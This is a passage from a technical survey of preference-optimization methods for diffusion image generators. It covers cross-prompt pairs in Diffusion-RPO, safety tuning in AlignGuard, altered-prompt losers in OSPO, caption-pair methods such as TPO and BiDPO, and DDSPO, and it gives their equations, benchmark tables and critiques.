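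| All pairs, weights from prompt similarity | 78.5% |

Treating all comparisons alike did worse than leaving out the cross-prompt ones, so the gain depends on picking related prompts. It also depends on having enough of them, since RPO's win rate was 71.5% with only two pairs per processor. Each figure comes from 256 dialogues, so the standard error is almost three points, but RPO also beat DPO by five and nine points on two Llama 2 models. Its lead on a summarization task was about one point.

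Some of this gain may come from a smaller $\beta$ rather than from the other prompts. The weights for each winner add up to one, so they shrink the constant $\beta$ in every comparison. In a batch of eight unrelated prompts, a same-prompt pair would keep about half of its original $\beta$. DPO did much better with a smaller $\beta$, scoring 58.6% at 0.8, 64.9% at 0.5 and 72.3% at 0.1. Yin and colleagues did not test DPO with $\beta$ below 0.1.

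### How Diffusion-RPO weights the pairs

*Diffusion-RPO* applies the method to image generators, with two changes. The first concerns similarity. CLIP represents each prompt together with its image as one vector, and the distance $d_{ij}$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors of winner $i$ and loser $j$. The paper's abstract speaks of related content "across various modalities", which refers to this joint measure of text and image. Two images for the same prompt are therefore not at distance zero, as they would be if only the prompts counted. The weights are

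$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The second change moves the weight outside the logistic function. Write $a_i$ for the change in the model's denoising error on winner $i$ since the start of tuning, and $b_j$ for the change on loser $j$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-RPO}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\omega_{ij}\,\log\sigma\big(-B\,(a_i - b_j)\big)$$

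When all the weight is on the diagonal, this is the Diffusion-DPO loss. The extra comparisons add little computation, because the program computes each image's error only once and then subtracts the errors in all $M^2$ combinations. However, it also has to run CLIP on every image and prompt.

Suppose a batch contains three losers, at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from a winner. The nearest one belongs to the winner's own prompt. The temperature determines how much the other two count:

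| Temperature | Loser at 0.2 | Loser at 0.5 | Loser at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

At 0.01 the method is almost the same as DPO, unless a loser from another prompt is about as close as the winner's own loser. At 5 it compares every winner with every loser almost equally.

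### What the extra comparisons change

The extra comparisons may not change the first update. All differences are zero at that point, so how much a comparison counts depends only on its weight. Each winner's weights add up to one, so its gradient counts once in total. If the weights are equal, each loser's gradient also counts once, and the update is identical to DPO's. Otherwise, losers that resemble many winners count more than the rest.

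The methods diverge once the model starts to separate the images. Two states from the earlier numerical example, with $B = 10$, show this. In pair 1, the error has risen by 0.10 on the winner and 0.25 on the loser. In pair 2, it has fallen by 0.10 on the winner and risen by 0.05 on the loser. DPO gives both pairs a loss of 0.201, because the gap between the two changes is 0.15 in each. But comparing winner 1 with loser 2 gives a loss of 0.974, since the error has risen more on that winner than on that loser. This comparison pushes more than three times as hard as either same-prompt pair, and part of the push lowers the error on winner 1.

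Cross-prompt comparisons thus reveal an increase in error that both images of a pair share, unless it affects the whole batch equally. They might therefore keep the error on the winning images from rising, even if they add no information about human preferences. *Diffusion-RPO* does not test this explanation.

### Results on general preferences

For the main experiment, the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic for 2,000 updates of 512 pairs each. They used a temperature of 0.01 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.5 for SDXL. The table compares the results with those of Diffusion-DPO on two sets of test prompts.

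| Model and test prompts | HPSv2, DPO | HPSv2, RPO | PickScore, DPO | PickScore, RPO | ImageReward, DPO | ImageReward, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, HPSv2 prompts | 27.233 | 27.373 | 21.396 | 21.425 | 0.296 | 0.342 |
| SD 1.5, Parti-Prompts | 26.934 | 27.046 | 21.626 | 21.663 | 0.321 | 0.392 |
| SDXL, HPSv2 prompts | 28.082 | 28.658 | 23.159 | 23.208 | 1.049 | 1.046 |
| SDXL, Parti-Prompts | 27.637 | 28.456 | 22.894 | 22.980 | 1.032 | 1.077 |

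Diffusion-RPO scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The largest gains were in SDXL's HPSv2 score. On the HPSv2 prompts, it improved on DPO by 0.58, about three times DPO's improvement over the untuned model (0.18). Diffusion-RPO's images scored higher than DPO's on those prompts 64% of the time under HPSv2 and 57% under PickScore. Under CLIP they scored higher 49.6% of the time, so prompt following did not improve. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, plain SFT reached an HPSv2 score of 27.882 on the same prompts, well above both preference methods.

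These comparisons do not isolate the effect of cross-prompt pairs. The DPO models were checkpoints that Wallace and colleagues released, whereas the researchers trained the RPO models themselves, with their own settings. The paper does not report the fairest control, which would be the same training program with all the weight on same-prompt pairs. It also has no human evaluation, because the researchers consider such studies costly and hard to reproduce.

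The temperatures raise further doubts about whether cross-prompt comparisons help. The temperature of 0.01 used for Stable Diffusion 1.5 leaves almost no weight on other prompts, so the small advantage there probably comes from differences in training. SDXL's temperature of 0.5 does give other prompts substantial weight. If the loser from the same prompt is at a distance of 0.2 and seven losers from other prompts are at 0.8, those seven get about two-thirds of the weight. But a preliminary experiment in the paper's appendix reached almost the same HPSv2 score on SDXL, 28.660, with a temperature of 0.01. That experiment used a different loss, which adds SFT and has no reference model, and its PickScore was lower (22.827). It still shows that a high HPSv2 score does not require cross-prompt comparisons.

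Diffusion-RPO appears to have no published replication or direct successor, so the evidence on general preferences comes from this one set of runs.

### A task where every winner has the same style

The case for cross-prompt pairs is stronger in style alignment, a task the same researchers designed to make evaluation cheaper and easier to interpret. It uses the 10,000 pairs per style described earlier, with style-edited images as winners and the originals as losers. The score is again the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the tuned model's images and the winners (lower is better). Because the prompts and reference images come from the training set, the score measures how well the model has learned that set.

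| Training | SD 1.5, Van Gogh | SD 1.5, sketch | SD 1.5, winter | SDXL, Van Gogh | SDXL, sketch | SDXL, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.8 | 34.7 | 63.4 | 152.4 | 137.1 | 99.4 |
| RPO | 42.2 | 29.4 | 33.3 | 97.6 | 59.8 | 85.5 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 14.7 | 19.9 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 47.5 | 24.9 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| SFT, then RPO | 13.3 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |

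RPO beat DPO in all six cases, both with and without SFT first. RPO alone was still far worse than SFT, but a round of RPO after SFT gave the best result in every case. The researchers also saw typical faults in the DPO images, such as too much green in the Van Gogh backgrounds and snowflakes that hid the main subject.

The next table shows the results of varying the temperature on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two preference scores are for models tuned on Pick-a-Pic, and the FID is for the Van Gogh task after a first round of SFT.

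| Method and temperature | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Style FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.233 | 0.296 | 47.47 |
| RPO, 0.01 | 27.373 | 0.342 | 31.96 |
| RPO, 0.1 | 27.286 | 0.335 | 16.26 |
| RPO, 1 | 27.245 | 0.320 | 13.66 |
| RPO, 2 | 27.176 | 0.270 | 13.82 |
| RPO, 5 | 27.205 | 0.316 | 13.25 |

The two tasks work best at opposite temperature settings. Style FID fell from 31.96 to 13.25 as the temperature rose from 0.01 to 5, while the HPSv2 score was highest at 0.01. With nearly equal weights, the HPSv2 score was slightly below DPO's. All five runs used the same method, so this is better evidence than the comparison with the released checkpoints. It suggests that cross-prompt comparisons help a lot in teaching a style but do little or nothing for general preferences, at least on this model.

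However, not all of RPO's advantage over DPO on style comes from comparing images across prompts. At a temperature of 0.01, the nearest loser is almost certainly the unedited version of the winner, so the comparisons should be nearly the same as DPO's. RPO's FID was still 31.96, compared with DPO's 47.47. A difference in training, or chance, probably explains that part of the advantage.

In *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) give another explanation for DPO's poor results on styles. DPO measures all progress against the reference model, which they argue holds training back when the desired images are unlike anything that model makes. Their method, MaPO, drops the reference model and combines SFT on the winner with a bounded term that rewards a gap between the winner's and the loser's errors. They tested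 it on SDXL with same-prompt pairs for cultural representation, safety and a cartoon style. MaPO's lead over DPO was largest for the cartoon style, where the training images differed most from the model's own. Teaching a style may therefore not require cross-prompt comparisons, though Hong and colleagues did not compare MaPO with Diffusion-RPO.

### When an assumed label is correct

The two tasks differ in how often the assumed labels are right. In the Van Gogh data, every winner has the desired style and every loser lacks it, so all cross-prompt labels are valid. For example, a painted castle beats an unedited photograph of a dog because style is the only criterion. The differences in subject matter vary at random and tend to average out. Weighting all pairs equally makes sense here because distant pairs are as reliable as close ones.

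General taste has no such common criterion. Suppose that image quality varies in the same way for all prompts and that every same-prompt label is correct. The winner of one pair is then better than the loser of another unless both images in the first pair are worse than both in the second. That exception is one of six equally likely arrangements, so 83% of the assumed labels are right. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality does between images for one prompt, the figure falls to about 73%. With larger differences between prompts, it approaches 50%. Errors in the original labels also reduce it.

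These labels also contain no new observations. Someone who prefers fox A to fox B and bridge C to bridge D has not compared fox A with bridge D. The method has to assume the answer for every cell outside the diagonal.

### The term that no longer cancels

A further problem is that DPO's derivation assumes a shared prompt, which is what makes the unknown $\log Z$ drop out. For a winner under prompt $c_i$ and a loser under prompt $c_j$, the difference in reward is

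$$r(c_i,x^w_i) - r(c_j,x^l_j) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x^w_i|c_i)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_i|c_i)} - \beta\log\frac{p^*(x^l_j|c_j)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_j|c_j)} + \beta\log\frac{Z(c_i)}{Z(c_j)}$$

RPO and Diffusion-RPO leave out the last term. For example, suppose all images for prompt A have a reward of about 2 and all images for prompt B a reward of about 0. Since $Z(c)$ is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, it is about $e^{2/\beta}$ for A and 1 for B, and the missing term is about 2. The images for each prompt are about equally good, so the ideal model is the same as the reference model.

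With the missing term included, a comparison of A's winner with B's loser would start with a lead of 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance of winning and a loss of 0.127. Without the term, the lead is 0 and the loss is 0.693, so training pushes the two images apart for no reason. Comparing B's winner with A's loser is worse, because people would choose A's image 88% of the time but the method marks B's image as the winner.

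Yin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the weights limit it, because similar prompts should have similar values of $Z$ and dissimilar prompts get little weight. However, $Z$ depends on how good the model's images are for a prompt, and a small change in wording can change this a lot. "Three apples" and "seven apples" are similar in meaning, but a generator that counts poorly will do much better on the first. The argument also requires a low temperature, because all prompts get nearly equal weight at the high temperatures that work best for style.

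Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, derive the same leftover term for vision-language models. Some methods for those models compare the probability of one written answer given the correct picture with its probability given an altered one. The two sides have different inputs, so $Z$ does not cancel, and Deng and colleagues describe the result as an uncontrolled offset that differs from sample to sample. They instead show the model both pictures at once and tell it which one to describe, so that the preferred and rejected answers have the same input. The term also remains when winner and loser each have their own caption, as in *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2025).

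Diffusion-RPO can also be read more favorably. $\beta\log Z(c)$ is a kind of average reward for the reference model's images, with extra weight on the best ones. Subtracting it from an image's reward shows how the image compares with what the model usually makes for that prompt. A loss that leaves out the $Z$ term effectively compares two images after adjusting each for the difficulty of its prompt. An excellent picture of a hard scene can then rank above a mediocre picture of an easy one, which is a reasonable preference to teach.

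This reading justifies many of the assumed labels, but not all. In some Pick-a-Pic pairs, both images will be much better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually produces, and the losing image may be one that should be preferred to winners from other pairs. The adjustment also cannot substitute for a real judgment.

### Safe and unsafe images under the same prompt

A pair can use images from two prompts without the leftover term if both images are compared under one of those prompts. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) lists this as one of several existing setups for aligning generators. The builder alters the prompt, generates an image from the altered version and uses that image as the loser, so the label is determined by how the pair is built.

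*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of related prompts to make generators safer. A language model wrote prompts for 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence, hate and sexual content. It then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful concept while changing as little else as possible. This gave 23,690 prompt pairs, of which 15,690 were for training. The generator to be tuned produced an image from each prompt in a pair.

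Write $c^u$ and $c^s$ for the unsafe and safe prompts, and $x^u$ and $x^s$ for their images. The loss compares the same two images twice:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^s \text{ over } x^u \mid c^u) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^s \text{ over } x^u \mid c^s)$$

Both sides of each term share a prompt, so $Z$ cancels in both terms. The first term uses the unsafe prompt, and its winner deliberately does not show what was requested, which teaches the model not to follow such prompts. The second term uses the safe prompt, where the safe image is also the better match. This term is meant to keep the model from becoming worse at following ordinary prompts.

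Liu and colleagues trained a separate LoRA, a small set of added weights, for each of the seven categories. To merge the LoRAs, they ran 100 unsafe prompts and, for each unit of the network, kept the version that most often gave the strongest response. Training took about two hours per category for Stable Diffusion and 18 for SDXL on a single workstation processor.

The merged model produced far fewer harmful images. Two automatic detectors flagged 51% of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5's images on the test prompts and 7% after tuning. On two sets of unsafe prompts written by people, the share fell from 36% to 11% and from 52% to 16%. With the best competing method, which erases concepts from the model, the detectors flagged 22%, 25% and 21% on the three sets. SDXL improved similarly, from 49% to 9% on the test prompts. The tuned models also produced fewer harmful images from prompts that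 attackers had optimized to look harmless. Under the most effective attack, the detectors flagged 67% of images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12% from the tuned version.

Liu and colleagues also tried other winners for the unsafe prompts. The last column gives CLIPScore on ordinary photo captions. A lower score means the model follows harmless prompts less well.

| Winner under the unsafe prompt | Flagged images | CLIPScore |
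|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 51% | 33.52 |
| Black image | 21% | 31.22 |
| Unsafe image with a warning sign on top | 16% | 33.05 |
| Image from the safe prompt, without the second loss term | 16% | 30.78 |
| Image from the safe prompt, with both terms | 7% | 32.32 |

A safe image of a similar scene worked better than a visual refusal. This fits the evidence on visually matched pairs, since the two images should differ mainly in the harmful part. The second loss term seems to improve both safety and prompt following.

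These differences may be less reliable than they look. When Liu and colleagues trained on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, the share of flagged images was 10%, 16%, 17% and 7%, respectively. There is no obvious reason why half the data should work worse than a tenth, so differences of several points between runs may be due to chance. The drop from 51% to 7% is far too large for chance to explain.

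The assumed labels are imperfect here too. The detectors flagged only about half of the original model's images on the unsafe test prompts, so many losers in the training set were probably harmless. A pair with a harmless loser is mostly wasted, but it does little damage because the safe image is still an acceptable winner. Running the detectors on the losers before training would remove most of these pairs with little compute.

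Ordinary DPO succeeded in AlignGuard, but Hong and colleagues found that it improved SDXL's safety much less than their own method did. One likely reason is that Hong and colleagues generated their images with FLUX, whereas AlignGuard's came from the model being trained, so the model could already make the winning images. The two teams also used different prompts, settings and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

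### Losers made from altered prompts

The same construction can target prompt following. The usual practice is to generate several images for a prompt and pair the best with the worst. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed in *OSPO* that both images often get the same parts of the prompt right and the same parts wrong, so the label carries no information about prompt following.

OSPO makes sure that the loser has a specific fault by asking for it. The generator it trains, Janus-Pro, is not a diffusion model. It is a multimodal language model that can read and write text, answer questions about pictures and generate an image as a sequence of discrete codes, one after another. The model can therefore do every step of the work itself:

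1. It writes a prompt, such as one that specifies the colors or positions of several objects.
2. It makes three altered versions by replacing, swapping or dropping an object or attribute.
3. It expands the original and each altered version together, adding the same background details to both.
4. It generates one image from each expanded prompt.
5. It breaks the original prompt into yes-or-no questions and answers them for every image.

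OSPO uses the questions to drop any pair whose intended winner scores too low, or whose intended loser satisfies every part of the original prompt despite the alteration. From the remaining pairs for each prompt, it keeps the one with the best winner. Training then compares the two images under the short original prompt, although neither image came from exactly that wording. About 20,000 of 25,000 prompts yielded a usable pair.

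Janus-Pro generates its codes in order, so the loss can use an image's probability directly instead of denoising errors. The loss is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model. It gives extra weight to the parts of the image that show the objects in the prompt and includes an SFT term for the winner.

The table compares OSPO with SILMM, an earlier method in which the same model pairs its best and worst images for one prompt. The first three columns show scores from 0 to 1 on T2I-CompBench++, which tests whether objects have the requested attributes.

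| Model | Color | Shape | Texture | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B, untuned | 0.522 | 0.327 | 0.405 | 0.80 | 83.8 |
| With SILMM | 0.739 | 0.433 | 0.580 | 0.80 | 84.6 |
| With OSPO | 0.857 | 0.639 | 0.773 | 0.83 | 85.6 |

OSPO improved attributes much more than SILMM did, but its training prompts follow the categories of T2I-CompBench++, so that benchmark favors it. The prompts in GenEval and DPG-Bench do not overlap with the training data. OSPO scored 0.03 higher than the untuned model on GenEval and just under 2 points higher on DPG-Bench. The two methods also differ in their losses, so the table does not isolate the effect of altering the prompts.

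In ablations on the same model, adding shared background details raised the average attribute score from 0.641 to 0.756. Without the questions that filter and select pairs, the score was 0.716. Giving object regions extra weight in the loss made almost no difference, since an unweighted loss with SFT scored 0.755. Removing the SFT term raised the attribute score to 0.776 but lowered GenEval from 0.831 to 0.794, no better than the untuned model.

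The full procedure took 20 hours on eight A100 processors. Training took less than two of those hours, and the rest went into writing prompts, generating images and answering questions.

The data procedure doesn't depend on how Janus-Pro generates images. Diffusion-DPO accepts any two finished images and a prompt, so a developer could also use losing images from altered prompts to train a diffusion model, with a separate language model to write the prompts and a vision-language model to check the results. Oh and colleagues did not train a diffusion model, and the size of their gains may not carry over. Reddy and colleagues' similar method, based on misspelled words, did work on diffusion models, but they made each pair from a single picture, which kept the backgrounds much more alike than those of two separately generated images would be.

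## Pairs of captions for one image

OSPO alters a prompt to obtain a worse image, but it still has to generate that image and check that it has the intended fault. It takes less work to keep one good image and alter only its caption, because the preference is then between two texts and nobody has to make or judge a second image. For example, a picture of a red ball and a blue cube fits the caption "a red ball and a blue cube" but not "two red balls and a blue cube".

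### Preferring the true caption

*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* introduced Text Preference Optimization (TPO) in September 2025. TPO starts with good images that have accurate captions. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash then changes one element of each caption in one of four ways:

- Content, such as the number of objects: "two red balls and a blue cube"
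- Attributes, such as material or style: "a red glass ball and a blue cube"
- Space and motion: "a red ball on top of a blue cube"
- Context, such as weather or lighting: "a red ball and a blue cube in the rain"

Under the instructions, the altered caption must differ in meaning but still produce a similar picture, and it can't change colors. No step checks whether the altered caption is false. Adding descriptive adjectives is allowed, and the result may still be true. If "a red ball" becomes "a red glass ball" and the ball in the picture is glass, the altered caption is the better description and the preference label is wrong.

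#### Why the prompt-dependent term disappears

The two captions are different prompts, so one would expect the leftover $\log Z$ term of cross-prompt pairs. TPO avoids it by changing what the reward compares. The Bradley-Terry model now gives the chance that one caption beats another for a fixed image $x$:

$$P(c^w \text{ beats } c^l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(c^w,x) - r(c^l,x)\big)$$

The derivation then imagines a model that chooses captions for an image, and expresses the reward through that model's probabilities:

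$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(c|x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The normalizing constant now sums over captions, so it depends on the image. An image generator provides $p(x|c)$ instead of $p(c|x)$, but Bayes' rule connects them: $p(c|x) = p(x|c)\,p(c)/p(x)$. The prompts come from a dataset, so $p(c)$ is the same for both models and drops out:

$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)} - \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

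The last two terms depend only on the image, which both captions share, so they cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a diffusion model, write $e(x,c)$ for the change in denoising error on image $x$ under caption $c$ since the start of tuning. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(-B\,[\,e(x,c^w) - e(x,c^l)\,]\big)$$

This is the Diffusion-DPO loss with one image and two captions. It falls when the model gets better at denoising the image under the true caption, or worse under the false one.

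The cancellation has a drawback, because the objective behind it describes an ideal captioner, not an ideal generator. If tuning made sharp pictures half as probable under every caption, both sides of the comparison would change equally and the loss would stay the same. A pair of images can teach the model that the sharp one is better, but a caption pair contains only one image and provides no information about its quality.

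#### Limiting the push away from false captions

With the plain loss, image quality deteriorated after several hundred updates, probably because the model's error under the false caption could grow without limit. TPO therefore caps this error at the reference model's error plus a constant. Once the error exceeds the cap, the false caption no longer affects the update.

#### Data and results

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a public collection of AI-generated images, many from OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The model first went through SFT on the whole collection, with 17,500 updates of 256 images each. Preference training then used 100,000 of the images, in batches of 16, on two A100 GPUs.

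For comparison, the researchers also trained Diffusion-DPO on image pairs, with the original image as the winner and an image generated from the altered caption as the loser. The table shows how often each tuned model beat the untuned one on Parti-Prompts, in percent.

| Training after SFT | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 52.4 | 63.3 | 73.8 |
| DPO, losers from the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 71.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 64.9 |
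| DPO, losers from Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 71.9 | 48.7 | 64.1 | 73.4 |
| TPO | 74.6 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 78.8 |

TPO improved on SFT by about five to seven points on every measure, while training on image pairs helped on some measures and hurt on others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the image pairs, because TPO's loss had a cap and the image-pair loss apparently did not. The researchers also picked each model's best checkpoint using automatic scores like the ones in the table.

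A second experiment applied TPO to the winning images from Pick-a-Pic and altered versions of their prompts, without the losing images. TPO beat the published results of Diffusion-DPO on seven of eight measures. People had chosen the winning images, although the paper describes this as training without human annotation.

TPO avoids most of the compute needed to make synthetic pairs, because it replaces image generation with one short caption rewrite per image. However, it needs a large collection of good images with accurate captions, and the preparatory SFT processed about 4.5 million examples.

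### A separate caption for each image

*Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (February 2025) keeps both images of an ordinary preference pair and gives each its own caption. It attributes the weak results of Diffusion-DPO to two faults in existing datasets.

Pairs of images that share a prompt have two problems. First, winners and losers overlap in how well they match the prompt. In Pick-a-Pic, the winners' average CLIPScore with the prompt is only 1.3 points above the losers' (26.7 against 25.4). Second, the shared prompt describes the images poorly, especially the loser, so it gives the network less information for predicting the noise. If the prompt is "a red ball and a blue cube" and the loser shows a purple cube, the word "blue" misleads the network about that image.

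#### Making the captions

The researchers took 20,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic and kept about 17,000 after removing ties and very short or long prompts. They tried three ways of writing the texts:

- Captioning: a vision-language model, LLaVA or Emu2, describes each image in one sentence. It also sees the original prompt.
- Perturbation: the winner keeps the prompt, and a paraphrasing model called DIPPER rewords it for the loser.
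- Hybrid: LLaVA describes both images, and DIPPER rewords the loser's caption.

In the example, captioning might give "a shiny red ball and a blue cube" for the winner and "a red ball and a purple cube" for the loser. The hybrid method might turn the loser's caption into "a crimson sphere beside a violet block". DIPPER mostly changes the wording and keeps the meaning, so its paraphrases differ from TPO's deliberately false captions.

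The loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss, except that each image is denoised under its own caption, so the $\log Z$ terms don't cancel. If the loser's caption is accurate, training also makes the model worse at drawing what the caption describes, such as a red ball and a purple cube, when a user asks for it.

#### Testing the diagnosis

The table compares versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1. ImageReward is on a normalized scale, and all rewording is at DIPPER's medium setting.

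| Winner's text | Loser's text | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | 20.30 | 25.17 | 55.8 | 0.478 |
| Prompt | Prompt (Diffusion-DPO) | 20.36 | 25.10 | 56.4 | 0.486 |
| Prompt | Prompt, reworded | 20.21 | 25.34 | 53.1 | 0.485 |
| Winner's caption | Winner's caption (Diffusion-DPO) | 20.40 | 25.19 | 56.6 | 0.496 |
| Winner's caption | Loser's caption | 20.46 | 25.10 | 56.5 | 0.497 |
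| Winner's caption | Loser's caption, reworded | 20.57 | 25.62 | 58.2 | 0.510 |
| Winner's caption | Winner's caption, reworded | 20.59 | 25.73 | 58.5 | 0.501 |

Longer and more accurate captions helped a little, even in ordinary Diffusion-DPO, which uses one caption for both images. But giving the losing image its own caption barely changed these scores. The clear gain came from rewording, and it was just as large when the reworded caption described the winning image. If a caption that didn't fit the losing image were harmful, that version should have scored lower.

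The evidence on overlap is also weak. LLaVA's captions raised the CLIPScore gap between winners and losers from 1.3 to about 4.3, which the paper counts as a success, but part of the increase comes from less accurate captions for the losers. Those captions scored 26.5 when LLaVA was given the prompt and 28.3 when it wasn't. The paper also argues that widening the gap helps up to a threshold, but the results for weak, medium and strong rewording barely differ.

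A formal argument in the paper's appendix has a sign error, so it doesn't settle the matter. In the argument, the loss falls as a certain margin grows, but the loss as written rises.

It is unclear why rewording helps. Using a distinct style of text for losers may partly separate the two halves of the loss, so that unlearning the loser does less damage to the model's behavior under normal captions. The choice of $\beta$ mattered at least as much as the captions. Reducing it from 5,000 to 500 in the hybrid method raised HPSv2.1 from 25.62 to 26.42 and GenEval from 0.510 to 0.521. The researchers did not report the same change for Diffusion-DPO.

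### Two images that exchange captions

A caption that is false for one image can be true for another. *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, BiDPO, on this fact. BiDPO targets prompts that combine several objects, attributes and relations.

#### Building the pairs and regions

The team collected 49,725 captions and had FLUX generate two to four images for each. Because FLUX doesn't always follow its prompt, they wrote new captions from what the images actually showed:

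1. A language model extracts the objects from the original caption.
2. A detector and a segmentation model locate each object in the image.
3. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B describes each located object, and a template combines the descriptions into a new caption.
4. Qwen proposes a different attribute or relation, and an image editor changes the picture to match.
5. Qwen answers questions about both pictures, and the team discards pairs that fail.

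An image of "a red ball and a blue cube" may thus be paired with one in which the ball is green. When an image has exactly two objects, the procedure also swaps or copies attributes, which gives "a blue ball and a red cube", "a red ball and a red cube" and "a blue ball and a blue cube". Spatial relations are hard to edit into a finished image, so for these a language model writes two layouts and another generator draws both images.

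The resulting dataset contains 57,474 original and 94,502 edited images. Training used about 53,000 samples, including roughly 12,000 from VisMin, an existing dataset of images that differ only slightly.

#### The loss

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the original and edited images, with captions $c_1$ and $c_2$. BiDPO applies the caption loss to each image:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(-B[e(x_1,c_1)-e(x_1,c_2)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(-B[e(x_2,c_2)-e(x_2,c_1)]\big)$$

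The image preferences follow from these two caption preferences. The sum of the two square brackets stays the same if one regroups it by caption:

$$[e(x_1,c_1)-e(x_2,c_1)] + [e(x_2,c_2)-e(x_1,c_2)]$$

In the first bracket, the original image is now preferred under its caption, and in the second, the edited image is preferred under the other caption, so neither image is the loser overall.

For attributes and actions, a mask gives full weight to the boxes around the edited objects and half weight to the rest of the image. The team did not use the mask for counting and spatial relations, which depend on the whole image.

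#### What each half adds

The ablation on SDXL shows overall scores on three benchmarks, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | T2I-CompBench | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 |
| SFT | 43.3 | 52.3 | 73.2 |
| Image preferences only | 45.6 | 53.0 | 75.7 |
| Caption preferences only | 13.5 | 4.7 | 24.0 |
| Both | 53.1 | 60.7 | 77.5 |
| Both, with regions | 54.4 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

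After training on caption preferences alone, the model usually failed to draw even a single requested object. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of visual guidance. A more specific explanation is that, without the edited image, an altered caption appears only as the loser. The model can then lower its loss by denoising badly for a caption such as "a green ball", even though that is a normal request. In BiDPO, the same caption also appears with an image that matches it, so denoising badly for that caption raises the other half of the loss.

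TPO also uses altered captions only as losers, but it did not collapse, probably because of its cap on the error and its first round of SFT. A developer training on caption pairs alone should therefore treat a similar cap as essential.

The combination worked far better than image preferences alone, and SFT on the same data had no effect, so the contrast between texts contributed to the gain. Adding regions raised the score on each benchmark by another 1.3 or 1.4 points. Training took 13 hours on four H100 GPUs, not counting the long pipeline that built the data.

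### Altering the prompt to alter the target

The methods above compare how well a model denoises a picture under different texts. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses an altered text differently. In Diffusion-DPO, the network's target is the added noise. The paper's method, DDSPO, replaces that target with the predictions of two other models, one good and one bad.

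There are two ways to obtain these models, and only one needs labeled images:

- With labels, the developer copies the generator twice and runs SFT on winners for one copy and on losers for the other.
- Without labels, the frozen reference model plays both parts. It makes the good prediction from the full prompt $c$ and the bad one from a degraded prompt $c^-$.

For the version without labels, Kim and colleagues removed 40% to 70% of the words in each prompt at random. "A red ball and a blue cube" might become "a ball and cube". The reference model generated an image from each text, so the method still needs images, but nobody has to compare them. The loss, with $x^w$ from the full prompt and $x^l$ from the degraded one, is

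$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(-B\big[\|\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_t,c^-)-\epsilon_\theta(x^l_t,c)\|^2 + K\big]\Big)$$

The number $K$ is the squared distance between the reference model's predictions for $x^l_t$ under the two prompts, so training doesn't change it. The first term keeps the model close to the reference model. The second moves its prediction for "a red ball and a blue cube" away from the reference model's prediction for "a ball and cube", which strengthens the effect of the words missing from the shorter prompt. The model in training always receives the full prompt.

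This resembles guidance, the standard technique of pushing each denoising step away from the prediction made without a prompt. DDSPO appears to build some of that push into the network's weights.

The experiments on prompt following used 200,000 prompts from DiffusionDB and only 100 updates of 2,048 pairs. DDSPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.425 to 0.505. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO trained on the same generated images reached 0.484. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from contrasting images made from full and degraded prompts, and the rest from the new targets. DDSPO also raised SDXL's score from 0.523 to 0.605 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's from 0.712 to 0.738.

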